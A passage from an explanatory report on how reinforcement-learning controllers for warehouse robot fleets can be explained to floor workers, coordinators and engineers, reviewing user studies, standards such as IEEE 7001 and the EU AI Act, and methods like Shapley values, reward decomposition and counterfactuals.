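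The operator can still rely on the controller well or badly through slower decisions, such as choosing in advance which situations it may handle. A standing rule that sends every blocked-aisle case to a person would work only if the robots could wait for an answer. Explanations could help the operator choose such a rule after a shift, when no plan is about to expire. Testers would then have to judge the rule, because the number of individual decisions the operator accepted would not measure trust.

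The other case is a picker whose station is on the robots' floor. She walks past them all day because her job requires it, and she would do so even if she thought they were dangerous. Lee and See write that people are often "thrust into relationships with automation". She is vulnerable to the robots, so it makes sense to ask about her trust as an attitude. But a company would be wrong to cite her presence on the floor as evidence of that trust.

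Some of the worker's behaviour is still voluntary. She may keep further away than the rules require, take a longer route or press the emergency stop when a robot approaches. Whether these choices match the robots' reliability depends on how reliable the scanner and brakes are, and an explanation of the fleet's priorities gives her no information about either. If the explanation made her feel safer and she began stepping closer to moving robots, her trust would have risen without any improvement in the stop circuit. Her employer decides whether to rely on that circuit, and can inspect the test records and close the aisle.

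## What operators need to know

Operators include pickers who work on the same floor as the robots and coordinators who decide where to send technicians. An explanation that helps one group may be useless to the other. Each needs information relevant to the decisions they make, early enough to use it.

### Six jobs and their decisions

| Person | Typical decision | What would help | Time available |
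|---|---|---|---|
| Floor worker | Is it safe to step in? | Proof that the robots will stay still | Seconds |
| Floor coordinator | Which stoppage comes first? | Which stops will clear by themselves, and what the others are holding up | A few minutes at most |
| Site engineer | What do I change? | The cause of a jam, and the likely effect of a new layout or setting | Minutes to days |
| Manager | Is the controller meeting our goals? | Throughput, late orders and the compromises between them | Weeks |
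| Safety officer | May people work in this area? | Hazards, test records and the limits of the stop functions | Before work starts |
| Accident investigator | What happened, and could it happen again? | Time-stamped logs of sensor readings and commands | Weeks or months |

Managers, safety officers and investigators don't usually restart or repair robots, but they help decide how other people work with them.

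A floor worker who wants to pick up a dropped tote has to know that the robots nearby will stay where they are. She can't infer this from the reason one of them has stopped. A robot waiting for traffic sets off again as soon as the junction clears, so she could get hurt if she took even a true explanation as permission to step in. She needs a gate or switch that keeps the robots still, and a light showing that it is working.

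IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) describes a coordinator's job at an Amazon site in Tracy, California, where about 200 Proteus robots move carts. Briana Brager, a former picker, is a process assistant there, informally called the "quarterback". She monitors the machines and sends colleagues where they are needed when equipment stops or packages get stuck. She trained intensively for two weeks and then did job shadowing.

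An invented example shows what such a person needs from the fleet software. A coordinator has one technician, who takes five minutes to reach and fix a stopped robot. Robot A stands in a dead end with nothing behind it. Robot B stands at a junction with three robots queuing behind it, and two more join every minute. If the queue vanishes once robot B moves, a stop of $T$ minutes there costs

$$4T+T^2$$

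robot-minutes of standing still. Sending the technician to A first costs 5 robot-minutes at A and 140 at B. Going to B first costs 45 at B and 10 at A, which saves 90 overall. But if robot B is only waiting for traffic and will leave after one minute, it costs 5 either way, and the technician should go to A.

The right choice depends on whether robot B will move by itself and how many robots it is holding up. The coordinator does not need to know why the network ranked robot B low, though the reason could matter a great deal to a developer who sees the same jam every morning.

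*Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) similarly divides explanation needs by stage of work. Developers need detailed explanations that they can compare across versions of a policy. Domain experts who judge whether a policy is ready need a summary of its learned behaviour. Once the policy is running, end users need fast, concise explanations that don't disrupt their work. These are recommendations from a survey and position paper, not findings about warehouse staff.

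### What planning experts would ask

Brandao and colleagues tried to find out what people might ask about a multi-robot planner's output. They interviewed four experts for about an hour each. Two worked on warehouse automation, one on mining, construction and transport, and one on computer games. Ten experts, from PhD students to university faculty, filled in a questionnaire. They explained a planner's behaviour in three animated examples, criticised explanations the researchers had prepared, and suggested additions to a draft list. The researchers stopped recruiting when the answers no longer produced new kinds of question or explanation.

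The resulting list has more than 20 "why" questions in five groups:

| Subject of the question | Examples |
|---|---|
| The plan | Why did this robot wait here for so long? Why is this area congested? |
| The measure of success | Why is this plan not the best possible? |
| Consistency | Why is there always congestion in this area? |
| The algorithm | Why does it take so long to find a path on this map? |
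| The design | Why do I need this many robots? |

The interviewees with warehouse experience expected site engineers to ask mostly about the plan. These engineers may have to repair a robot or keep traffic out of an area during maintenance, and they need to know which setting will produce the behaviour they want. Layout designers might use explanations to decide where to move a packing station. Developers, who spend much of their time tuning the planner's cost function, would ask why a robot took one path when they expected another.

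Several participants said that a jam often begins with a *core event*, such as one robot blocking a path, which sets off a cascade. They wanted explanations to identify that event and the chain that followed. At the junction in the invented warehouse, the core event is probably the fallen carton. The operator's options all concerned the waiting robot, but the most useful action might be to have someone remove the carton.

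Participants also objected to explanations that covered only one robot or one pair of robots. They wanted to know which robots were critical and which other robots a decision affected. With hundreds of robots, even these experts sometimes had little intuition for what a good solution looked like, so a full list of interactions would hardly help an operator on the warehouse floor.

The amount of detail also has to vary with the reader. A coordinator may need to know only that diverted robots have to pass first. An engineer would want the precedence rule and the settings that affect it, and a developer might want the scores of the rejected plans. One event can also have several correct explanations, based on the map, the priorities or the algorithm, so someone has to choose which to show.

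Most working planners don't search for the best plan, so when an operator asks why a robot went a certain way, the answer may be that the planner missed a better route. Brandao and colleagues warn that explanations about the algorithm can be hard to compute, because the software may have to search through alternative settings and heuristics (the rules of thumb that guide a planner's search). *maPO*, by Muppasani, Dey and colleagues (2026), is an attempt to answer such questions from a planner's logs.

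The study is a good source of questions, but it can't show how common or useful they are on a warehouse floor. Brandao and colleagues deliberately chose experts, and they recommend later studies with site engineers. They also asked about planners in general. Only one of the several dozen example explanations mentions learning, which is that the algorithm did not train on similar cases. Another refers to the priority order the planner imposed. In the MIT and Symbotic system, that answer would immediately raise the question of why the network proposed that order.

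### What warehouse workers have asked for

There seems to be no published study in which warehouse fleet operators say what they need explained about the fleet's controller. *CE-MRS* (2024), a paper on explanations for multi-robot systems, says the field still needs longer studies in real settings. Researchers have asked warehouse staff about robots, but mostly about accepting or working near them.

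For *From Implementation to Acceptance*, Bosch, Caris and colleagues interviewed 20 operators, assistant foremen and coordinators at two warehouses of a Belgian logistics company. Staff at one site had only been introduced to the pallet-moving robots, and the other site had tested the robots but not fully deployed them, so the interviewees could say little about daily work with a running fleet. Early findings suggest that bad experiences with previous technology or with test phases can lead workers to reject the robots completely. Bosch and colleagues consider demonstrating safety a good first step towards regaining trust.

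The closest evidence comes from Amazon. Fraune and Knepper, in *But Where Are You Going?!*, combine five small studies of robots that move carts among people:

- 24 workers took part in focus groups, half of whom had experience with the robot in question.
- A researcher spent a shift moving carts by hand, with no robots present.
- 16 people walked around a moving robot and said aloud what they noticed.
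- 8 workers and 3 general managers took part in a study of Proteus, in which the workers walked among the robots.
- 20 workers and managers acted out encounters by playing the robots and the people themselves.

The workers most wanted consistent motion, with straight paths and no sudden reversing. They wanted robots to keep their distance, slow down at blind corners and signal turns. Many also wanted a sign that a robot had noticed them, such as a brief stop or a beep. One participant suggested a label on the back of each Proteus showing the number of its destination chute.

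That label would show the robot's destination, which the fleet software already has, and help a worker choose her own route, but it would not explain why the robot was going there. Most of the other requests also concern what a robot will do next rather than how it reached its decision.

The study also shows that people can draw unsafe conclusions from a robot's movements. When a robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, one participant concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person. The stop was evidence about the brakes, but not about whether the sensors could detect people. Training or a clear signal from the safety system could correct this mistake, whereas smoother driving might only make it less obvious.

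Fraune and Knepper had few participants, and one researcher sorted all the comments into themes. They have not tested the recommendations in the field, and people may dislike behaviour they once asked for. However, their findings on motion are consistent with those of a separate experiment. *Perceived Safety During Human-Robot Interaction with an Autonomous Mobile Robot* (2026) varied a robot's shelf height, speed and path during a simulated loading task, and speed and path had the largest effects overall.

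Workers may have more reason to ask about priorities if they start giving robots tasks directly. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that Amazon is testing a version of Proteus in its labs that takes instructions in plain language and works out the priority, route and timing itself. Amazon plans to use it in Europe from the first half of 2027. Someone who asks such a robot to fetch an urgent cart will want to know whether it is treating the task as urgent.

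### Behaviour that needs no explanation

If workers mainly want robots to move predictably, explanations may be the wrong thing to build, since people don't need to ask why a robot did what they expected. The mining and transport expert whom Brandao and colleagues interviewed thought *explicability*, the degree to which a robot's behaviour matches people's expectations, might be more urgent than explanation where people work beside robots.

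This argument is strong for floor workers, who are pushing carts and have no time to read messages. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical hospital cleaning robot whose designers reason the same way. They decide that it doesn't need to answer questions because it has few behaviours, and lights and sounds show what it is doing.

Brandao and colleagues reply that people may need a long time with complex robots before the robots' behaviour matches their expectations, and that explanations can shorten that time. Five minutes of training could teach a new picker that robots often wait at an empty junction for traffic she can't see, so the wait would no longer surprise her.

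The argument is weaker for coordinators. They step in after something has gone wrong, and a jam can look strange even if each robot has followed a familiar rule. Restricting the fleet to moves that people expect could also reduce throughput.

Predictability also differs from *legibility*. A predictable robot moves as people expect if they know its destination, while a legible one reveals its destination by how it moves, perhaps by drifting towards an aisle well before the turn. The two can conflict because the early drift may look odd to someone who already knows where the robot is going. Fraune and Knepper's participants preferred turn signals, which make the destination clearer without changing the path, and did not ask for legible motion.

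*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* describes an experiment that varied explainability, legibility and predictability separately. All three affected people's acceptance of the robot and their trust in its performance. The researchers found no significant interaction between them, so there was no sign that explanations mattered less when the robot was predictable. But ratings of acceptance and trust don't show whether people made better decisions about the robot.

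### Three levels of situation awareness

In 1995, human factors engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen to them. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) notes that Endsley treats situation awareness as a state of knowledge, separate from the process of acquiring it. A coordinator can therefore study a screen carefully and still have poor situation awareness if the screen leaves out a fallen carton.

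Researchers have adapted the levels to explanations but disagree slightly about what to explain. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) defines a perception-level explanation as one that describes the current state of the world, while *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) defines it as one that tells users which decision the AI made. An operator at the junction needs both, because knowing that robot 41 is waiting is not much use without knowing that the next aisle is blocked.

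The situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model applies the levels of situation awareness to what a machine should show people. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) presents its layers as "what", "why" and "what if", with more detail available when users ask for it. "What if" covers the alternatives the machine could have chosen. Coordinators usually need a plain forecast of what the robot will do next more urgently than they need these alternatives.

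Applied to the junction, the levels give different answers for each possible cause of the stop:

| Cause | What is happening | What it means | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The safety circuit has cut the power | A person may be in the robot's way | It should stay stopped while the scanner detects someone, so don't override it |
| Low priority | The robot is waiting for diverted traffic | Other robots have precedence | It should leave when the junction clears |
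| Inserted wait | The robot is pausing for a few time steps | Another robot is about to cross | It should leave within seconds |
| Deadlock | Several robots are waiting in a ring | None of them can move | Nothing will change until someone intervenes |

A useful message might be "Waiting for traffic from blocked aisle 14. Expected to leave in 20 seconds." If the robot is still there after a minute, the operator knows the forecast was wrong and can look for a deadlock. The software would have to update the estimate each time it replans and show when the estimate is uncertain. A stop triggered by the safety scanner needs a separate indicator driven by the safety circuit itself, because fleet software that only infers the cause could lead an operator to restart a robot that has stopped because someone is in its way.

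If the message gives the right cause, an operator can choose correctly in all four cases without knowing how the network produces its rankings.

Researchers usually measure situation awareness with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They pause a simulation, hide the display and ask questions that test perception, comprehension and projection. In a warehouse test, they could ask which robots had stopped, why robot 41 was waiting and which robot would move first. Comparing the answers with and without an explanation would show which of these it improved, if any. An operator could answer every question correctly and still restart the wrong robot, so the test should measure decisions too.

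*Understanding communications in medical emergency situations* (2019) objects that Endsley's model treats its levels as a sequence, when people begin interpreting a situation from the first thing they perceive. The model also describes one person's understanding, not a team's. This second problem is serious at the junction, where the coordinator may know that the robot is about to leave, while only the kneeling technician knows that he is about to reach across the aisle. Neither can plan safely unless they talk to each other, and a better screen for the coordinator won't tell the technician anything.

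### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a transparency standard for all kinds of autonomous systems. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* lists automated material handling as an example. The standard sets separate levels of transparency for users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal cases.

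Winfield and colleagues, who helped write the standard, explain the levels in the draft that preceded the published version of 2021. For robots, the levels for users and investigators are roughly these:

| Level | Users get | Investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing behaviour in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
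| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a warehouse robot with a suitable manual could comply without explaining any decision. Designers choose higher levels according to the risks. The choice of group also matters, because a coordinator is clearly a user, but a picker who only walks past the robots may count as a bystander. For bystanders, the draft starts with telling them that the machine is autonomous, then adds warnings and information about the data it records.

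Investigators might have trouble getting level 4 from a learned controller, because a log of the MIT and Symbotic system could not contain a readable reason for the network's rankings. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group also debated whether a log is enough or people need an interpretation of it. An interpretation is easier to use, but the system that generates it may introduce errors.

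The EU's AI Act is binding, but Articles 13 and 14 cover only high-risk systems, and a network that merely ranks robots may well not be one. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough that the organisations using it, called deployers, can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and known risks and, where applicable, any technical means of explaining its output. This information goes to the company running the warehouse, and Article 13 does not require a message to floor staff every time a robot stops.

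Article 14 requires the system's design to enable the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate, to understand what it can and can't do, notice faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system safely, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A coordinator who has a stop button but can't tell a deadlock from a planned wait would have only part of what Article 14 requires.

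Aviation guidance is more specific about timing. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates the explanations that end users need during operation from those that developers and investigators need. It asks applicants to decide what explanation each relevant output requires and to fit the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise. It also asks them to decide when the explanation should appear, given the urgency of the situation. EASA's guidance has no authority over warehouses, but a fleet designer could apply the same test, because even an accurate explanation is no help if it arrives after the coordinator has sent the technician to the wrong robot.

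## Explaining a single decision

A coordinator who asks why a robot is waiting may want to know what the controller reacted to, which goal the wait serves, what would make the robot move, or what the wait will lead to. Researchers have developed different methods for answering these questions. The table applies these methods to the robot at the junction in the invented warehouse.

| Method | Question | Possible answer at the junction |
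|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps and Shapley values | Which inputs mattered? | Mainly the technician's position, then the traffic |
| Reward decomposition | Which goals mattered? | Keeping away from the technician outweighed a faster delivery |
| Counterfactuals | What would have changed the action? | The robot would have driven on if the technician had been more than 7 metres away |
| Causal models | Through what chain does the action serve a goal? | Waiting keeps the junction free, so diverted robots get through and more totes arrive |

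All four methods explain what a learned policy chose, so they can't show that the scanner stopped the robot or that the repair routine made it wait. The examples below assume a learned policy that, unlike the MIT and Symbotic network, directly decides whether the robot waits or drives on, with the emergency stop still separate.

### Which inputs mattered

A saliency map highlights the inputs that most affect a policy's output. One method computes the gradient $|\partial\pi(s)/\partial s_j|$, which measures how much the output changes when input $j$ changes very slightly. This can miss the most important input. Suppose a policy commands zero speed whenever a person is within 1.5 metres. If someone is standing half a metre away, moving them by a centimetre does not change the commanded speed, so the gradient is zero even though the robot stopped because of that person.

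Perturbation methods make a larger change to the input, such as deleting a person from it, and compare the outputs before and after. But if two people are standing in front of the robot, deleting either one leaves the other, so the output stays the same and neither person appears to matter.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by trying every combination of inputs. The value for input $j$ is

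$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\left[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(s)-f_S(s)\right]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs and $f_S(s)$ is the output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The bracket is the difference that input $j$ makes when it joins the others. The fraction weights the combinations so that every order of adding the inputs counts equally.

Suppose the robot drives at 1 metre per second with nobody in front of it and stops if either of two people is there. The first person added lowers the speed by 1 and the second by 0. Averaging over both orders gives each person a Shapley value of −0.5. These values add up to the full drop in speed, but they are easy to misread. If one of the two people left, the robot would stay stopped rather than speed up to 0.5 metres per second.

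The software also has to replace the "unknown" inputs, usually with values from a set of reference situations. Shapley values therefore explain how a decision differs from the average output for that set. Heavy traffic might seem to be the main reason for a wait if the reference set came from a quiet night shift, but it might hardly count if the set came from the busiest hour.

The number of combinations also doubles with each input. Five inputs have 32 combinations, and 120 inputs, such as the paths of 120 robots, have more than 10<sup>36</sup>, so the software can only estimate the values for large systems.

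People don't find saliency maps easy to read. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a saliency map matched a clip of Pac-Man they had just seen. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second, where guessing would give 50%. Checking whether a map correctly describes the network requires separate tests.

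At the junction, a map that highlighted the technician would show the coordinator where to look, but not whether the robot was waiting to protect the technician or to let him clear the aisle sooner. It also would not predict when the robot would leave.

### Shapley values for a compressor controller

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner et al., 2025) applies Shapley values to an RL controller for a tool factory's compressed air supply. The plant has three 30-kilowatt compressors, one of which runs at a fixed speed. The policy receives the air pressure, a demand forecast and each compressor's current level, and sets the next levels. The reward penalises electricity costs, excess pressure and frequent switching.

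The team trained the policy in a simulator and tested it on data recorded at the factory. On one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller, mainly by keeping the pressure lower. The policy did not run the real compressors.

To explain single decisions, Bezold and colleagues chose nine cases that combined low, normal and high pressure with no, medium and full forecast demand. The most informative are those where the inputs conflict. With pressure at its maximum and demand forecast to be full, the contributions were:

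| Input | Contribution to total output |
|---|---|
| Pressure | −5.56 |
| Demand forecast | +3.51 |
| Current levels of the three compressors | −1.80 |
| Sum | −3.85 |

The numbers are on the network's own scale, where zero is the average output for the reference situations. An engineer can see that high pressure outweighed the expected demand, so the controller reduced the supply. With no demand forecast, both main inputs lowered the output, and the sum fell to −9.77.

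These values explain the combined output of all three compressors, so an operator couldn't use them to find out why the second compressor had slowed down and not the third. A fleet controller would have the same problem if its developers explained the fleet's total movement when the coordinator wanted to know about one robot.

Bezold and colleagues also computed gradients and found that the two methods mostly ranked the inputs in a similar order. But in one version of the controller, the first compressor's level was 28% as important as pressure according to the Shapley values and 8% as important according to the gradients. An operator shown only one of these figures would not see the disagreement. Both figures can be correct, because Shapley values measure an input's whole contribution, while gradients measure the effect of a tiny change.

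After only five rounds of training, a compressor's current level ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure and demand. Bezold and colleagues conclude that such explanations are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. But that strange ranking would be useful to a developer, because it shows that the policy isn't ready.

Bezold and colleagues argue that their results support using the controller in safety-critical industrial settings, although they call for more research on rare situations. The nine cases show that the policy responded sensibly to sensible inputs, but not that it would keep the pressure within limits if a sensor failed. No plant operators took part, so "trustworthy" in the title refers to the researchers' own assessment.

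### Which goals mattered

Reward decomposition splits the reward into types, such as delivery and congestion, and learns a separate action value for each. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues recommended splitting the reward to report what a policy had already earned. Reward decomposition also splits the predictions of future reward that the policy uses to choose. If $Q_c$ is the action value for reward type $c$, then

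$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The algorithm learns each $Q_c$ like an ordinary Q-value, but only from rewards of type $c$. The updates for every type must use the same next action, the one that the overall policy would take. If the delivery value were learned for a robot that always drives on and the congestion value for one that always waits, their sum would combine two behaviors that the robot cannot carry out together.

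In the junction example, the reward has three types, and the policy has learned these values:

| Reward type | Wait | Drive on | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 4.0 | 6.0 | −2.0 |
| Congestion | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Nearness to a person | −0.2 | −3.0 | +2.8 |
| Total | 3.3 | 2.0 | +1.3 |

The robot waits because 3.3 is more than 2.0. With only three types, the coordinator could read the whole table, but a real controller might have a dozen. A *minimal sufficient explanation* shortens the list to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. If $\Delta_c$ is the advantage of the chosen action for type $c$ and $d$ is the sum of its disadvantages, the explanation is the smallest set $M$ for which

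$$\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

In this case $d$, the delivery value lost by waiting, is 2.0. Nearness to a person contributes 2.8 in favour of waiting, which is enough by itself to outweigh that loss. Congestion also favours waiting, but the robot would have waited without it, so the explanation leaves it out. The message could be "Waiting because a person is close. This outweighs the slower delivery."

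The explanation gets longer if the technician is further away and driving on has a nearness value of −1.8. Waiting still wins, by 3.3 to 3.2, but nearness now contributes only 1.6, which is less than the 2.0 lost on delivery. The explanation must also include congestion, which brings the sum to 2.1. An operator might also want to see the margin, since a decision that wins by 0.1 is much closer than one that wins by 1.3.

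The method can't show which person the robot is avoiding or when that person will be out of the way, though a separate saliency map for the nearness value could identify the person. The numbers are in reward points, so −3.0 is not a probability of injury. The table shows how the policy balances delivery against nearness, but not whether that balance is right.

Developers also have to plan for reward decomposition before training, and they can only show the goals they included.

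### Reward decomposition in a simulated warehouse

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021), a master's thesis written at Ericsson, applies the method to a robot that shares a simulated warehouse with people. Ordinary navigation software sets the robot's speed. A learned policy then multiplies that speed by one of 12 factors, from 0, which stops the robot, to 1.4. The policy's inputs include the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of 12 directions.

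The reward has five components: distance from obstacles, suitable speed, progress towards the goal, collisions and turning direction. A collision subtracts 5,000 points, while the other components mostly range from −150 to 200. Iucci kept those four on a similar scale so that none would outweigh the others.

In one case, the robot had a person and several obstacles close by. The policy chose to stop, the action with the highest total on the bar chart. In another, the robot was moving fast and turning towards an obstacle. The policy chose a factor of 0.9, although 0.4 had the highest total.

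After training, the policy chose the action with the highest bar 44% of the time, compared with about 8% for random choice. The bars appear to show each action's immediate reward rather than the values the policy used, since it should have chosen the action with the highest value every time. An action with a lower immediate reward can be better in the long run, as in Li and colleagues' conveyor study, so the bars may not show why the policy chose it.

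This also affects the minimal sufficient explanation. When the chosen action has a lower total score than the alternative, its advantages can't outweigh its disadvantages, so no such explanation exists. Operators would therefore get no explanation when the robot passed over the action with the highest total score, which is when they would have most reason to ask for one.

The labels can also be misleading. The direction reward is meant to reward turning away from an obstacle and penalise turning towards it. But in the code printed in the thesis, the test for an obstacle straight ahead uses "or" where it needs "and", so it also accepts obstacles on the right. The next test, for whether the robot is turning, has the same mistake. If this is the code that ran, the robot was penalised whichever way it turned, unless the obstacle was on its left. Anyone who saw a large negative bar labelled "direction"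 would naturally conclude that the robot was turning the wrong way.

Iucci reports that the explanations helped reveal weaknesses in the policy. The new version used a wider range of speeds than an earlier one that was nearly always too cautious. Iucci also says the explanations built trust in the robot's choices, but the thesis includes no user study.

A worker near such a robot would mainly want to know whether it will stop for her, and the bars can't show that. During training, when the robot was moving fast with an obstacle less than 30 centimetres away, about 30% of the network's own choices kept the speed roughly the same or increased it.

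### Do people understand the maps and bars?

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test with 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game where it had to attack one of four objects on a map. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

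At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw its choice, along with any explanation their group received. Afterwards they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

People who saw both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (*p* = 0.005). Across all four groups, seeing reward bars had a significant effect (*p* = 0.012), while seeing saliency maps had a weaker effect that could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.086).

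People also learned different things from the two explanations. Of the 46 participants who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Eight people, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed a flaw in the agent's predictions. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its own side, although it never attacked a friendly object if it had another option. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly objects at random, and its action values still included those penalties. A warehouse robot could likewise learn an exaggerated penalty for being near people because of random moves that it no longer makes. A large bar for nearness to people would then correctly describe the policy but overstate the danger.

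Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. Some people with both explanations tried to consider everything on the screen, while people in the control group followed simpler rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the control group were right without any help. When the agent did something counterintuitive, every group could do worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

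The extra information also took time to use. Participants had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others. Those with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A coordinator at the junction has much less time. Anderson and colleagues suggest showing explanations on demand, which could suit an engineer studying a jam after the shift.

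The game was deliberately simple, and most participants had experience with similar games, so the results are little evidence of how warehouse staff would do with a large fleet. But they show why researchers need to test understanding and prediction separately.

### What would have changed the action

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have led to a different action. Usually the aim is to find the smallest one:

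$$s^*=\arg\min_{s'}\,\text{dist}(s,s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\pi(s')\neq\pi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the actual situation, $s'$ is a possible alternative, and "dist" measures how far apart they are.

In the junction example, driving on scores 2.0 and waiting scores 3.3. Suppose the nearness penalty for driving on is 12 divided by the distance to the technician in metres. At 4 metres, this gives the 3.0 in the table. If nothing else changes, the robot drives on if the penalty is below 1.7, which happens when the technician is more than about 7.1 metres away.

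Clearing the traffic would not change the decision, because driving on would score only 3.0 even if it caused no congestion. This is useful to a coordinator, who might otherwise send someone to deal with the traffic first.

An urgent delivery could also change the decision. If the delivery value of driving on rose from 6.0 to 7.5, the total would be 3.5 and the robot would drive past the technician, which few safety officers would want.

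Someone has to decide which of these changes counts as the smallest, because 3 metres and 1.5 points of delivery value have no natural common scale. The alternative also has to be possible, which rules out one where a robot is in two aisles at once. In a fleet, the software might also have to simulate the traffic again to find out whether the robot would have moved.

A simpler way to answer "why not?" is to compare two actions in the same situation. *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022) tested this in an online survey. Participants saw pictures or videos of four robot tasks and rated the usefulness of explanations from 0 to 10. Some explanations gave Q-values, while others gave the probability of completing the task. The researchers collected 228 responses and kept 183 after excluding people who had answered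 too quickly.

| Group | Q-values | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 84 people with little knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 people with a lot | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The less experienced group also preferred explanations that compared two actions. When the explanations included probabilities, this group rated the comparisons 7.88 on average, against 7.25 for explanations that mentioned only the chosen action. The experts slightly preferred the shorter version.

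The gap between 1.94 and 7.56 is large, and "this action has a Q-value of 0.621" is not much of an answer for most people. But the ratings don't show whether participants understood the robot any better. Participants also never had to work with the robot or predict its behaviour.

Some of the probabilities may contain no more information than the Q-values. One of the methods that Cruz and colleagues used estimates the probability of success as

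$$\hat P=\tfrac12\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R^T}+1$$

where $R^T$ is the total reward for finishing the task, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If $R^T$ is 1, a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%, which is the percentage shown for that action in the survey. Participants might reasonably have taken it to mean that the robot succeeds in about nine out of ten attempts, but the formula doesn't count attempts.

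A coordinator also can't tell what to do from a comparison of two actions. From "Driving on has a lower chance of success than waiting", the coordinator learns why the robot didn't drive on, but not whether moving the technician or clearing the traffic would get it going.

### How the action serves a goal

A causal model describes which things affect which others. With one, software can explain an action by following its effects until they reach something that earns a reward. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, developed a method that works roughly like this:

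1. People draw a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it affects, and label the arrows with the actions that produce the effects.
2. While the policy trains, the software uses its recorded steps to fit equations that estimate the size of each effect.
3. To answer "why?", the software follows the arrows from the action to the reward. It reports the first and last links and leaves out those in between.
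4. To answer "why not?", it uses the equations to simulate the other action and reports what differs.

The team used a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. In one example, someone asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than a barracks. The answer is that having more supply depots was desirable because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The model had compared the agent's actual state, with one depot, to a state with three, in which it would have built the barracks. The answer leaves out the number three, which might well be the most useful part for someone trying to predict the agent.

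In a warehouse, a causal chain might be that holding a robot back keeps a junction free, which lets diverted robots pass through, which increases deliveries. The short explanation would be "Waiting to keep the junction free, so that more totes are delivered." This leaves out the diverted robots, which the coordinator would need to watch to judge when the wait will end.

The fallen carton is also missing, but for a different reason. The chain runs forward from the robot's action to its goal, and the carton fell before the robot had to wait. The planning experts Brandao and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to identify the event that started a jam, which this kind of model doesn't do.

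The explanations also depend on what people include in the diagram. If they leave out the effect of a nearby person, the explanation can't include the technician, even if the policy reacted to him. Madumal and colleagues tested how well their models predicted an agent's next action in six simulated tasks, since a model that can't predict the agent is unlikely to help a person predict it. But a model can predict well and still produce the wrong explanation. If people happened to be nearby whenever traffic was heavy, the model might predict every wait correctly from the traffic, even if the policy was reacting to the people.

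In the user study reported in "Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens", 120 participants watched agents play StarCraft II and received explanations of the agents' actions. The researchers then measured how well participants could predict what the agents would do, how satisfied they were with the explanations and how much they trusted the agents. The causal explanations did better overall than the alternatives, but their effect on trust was not statistically significant, although the abstract lists trust among the measures that improved. An explanation may therefore help people predict a controller without making them trust it more.

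Few newer experiments seem to test whether people understand explanations of single RL decisions. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes one, which also uses a strategy game. In one question, participants see that the enemy is preparing to build heavy units and choose the agent's most likely plan from eight options, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units. One group sees a small causal model of the current situation. The control group has no causal model but can look back at earlier states of the game.

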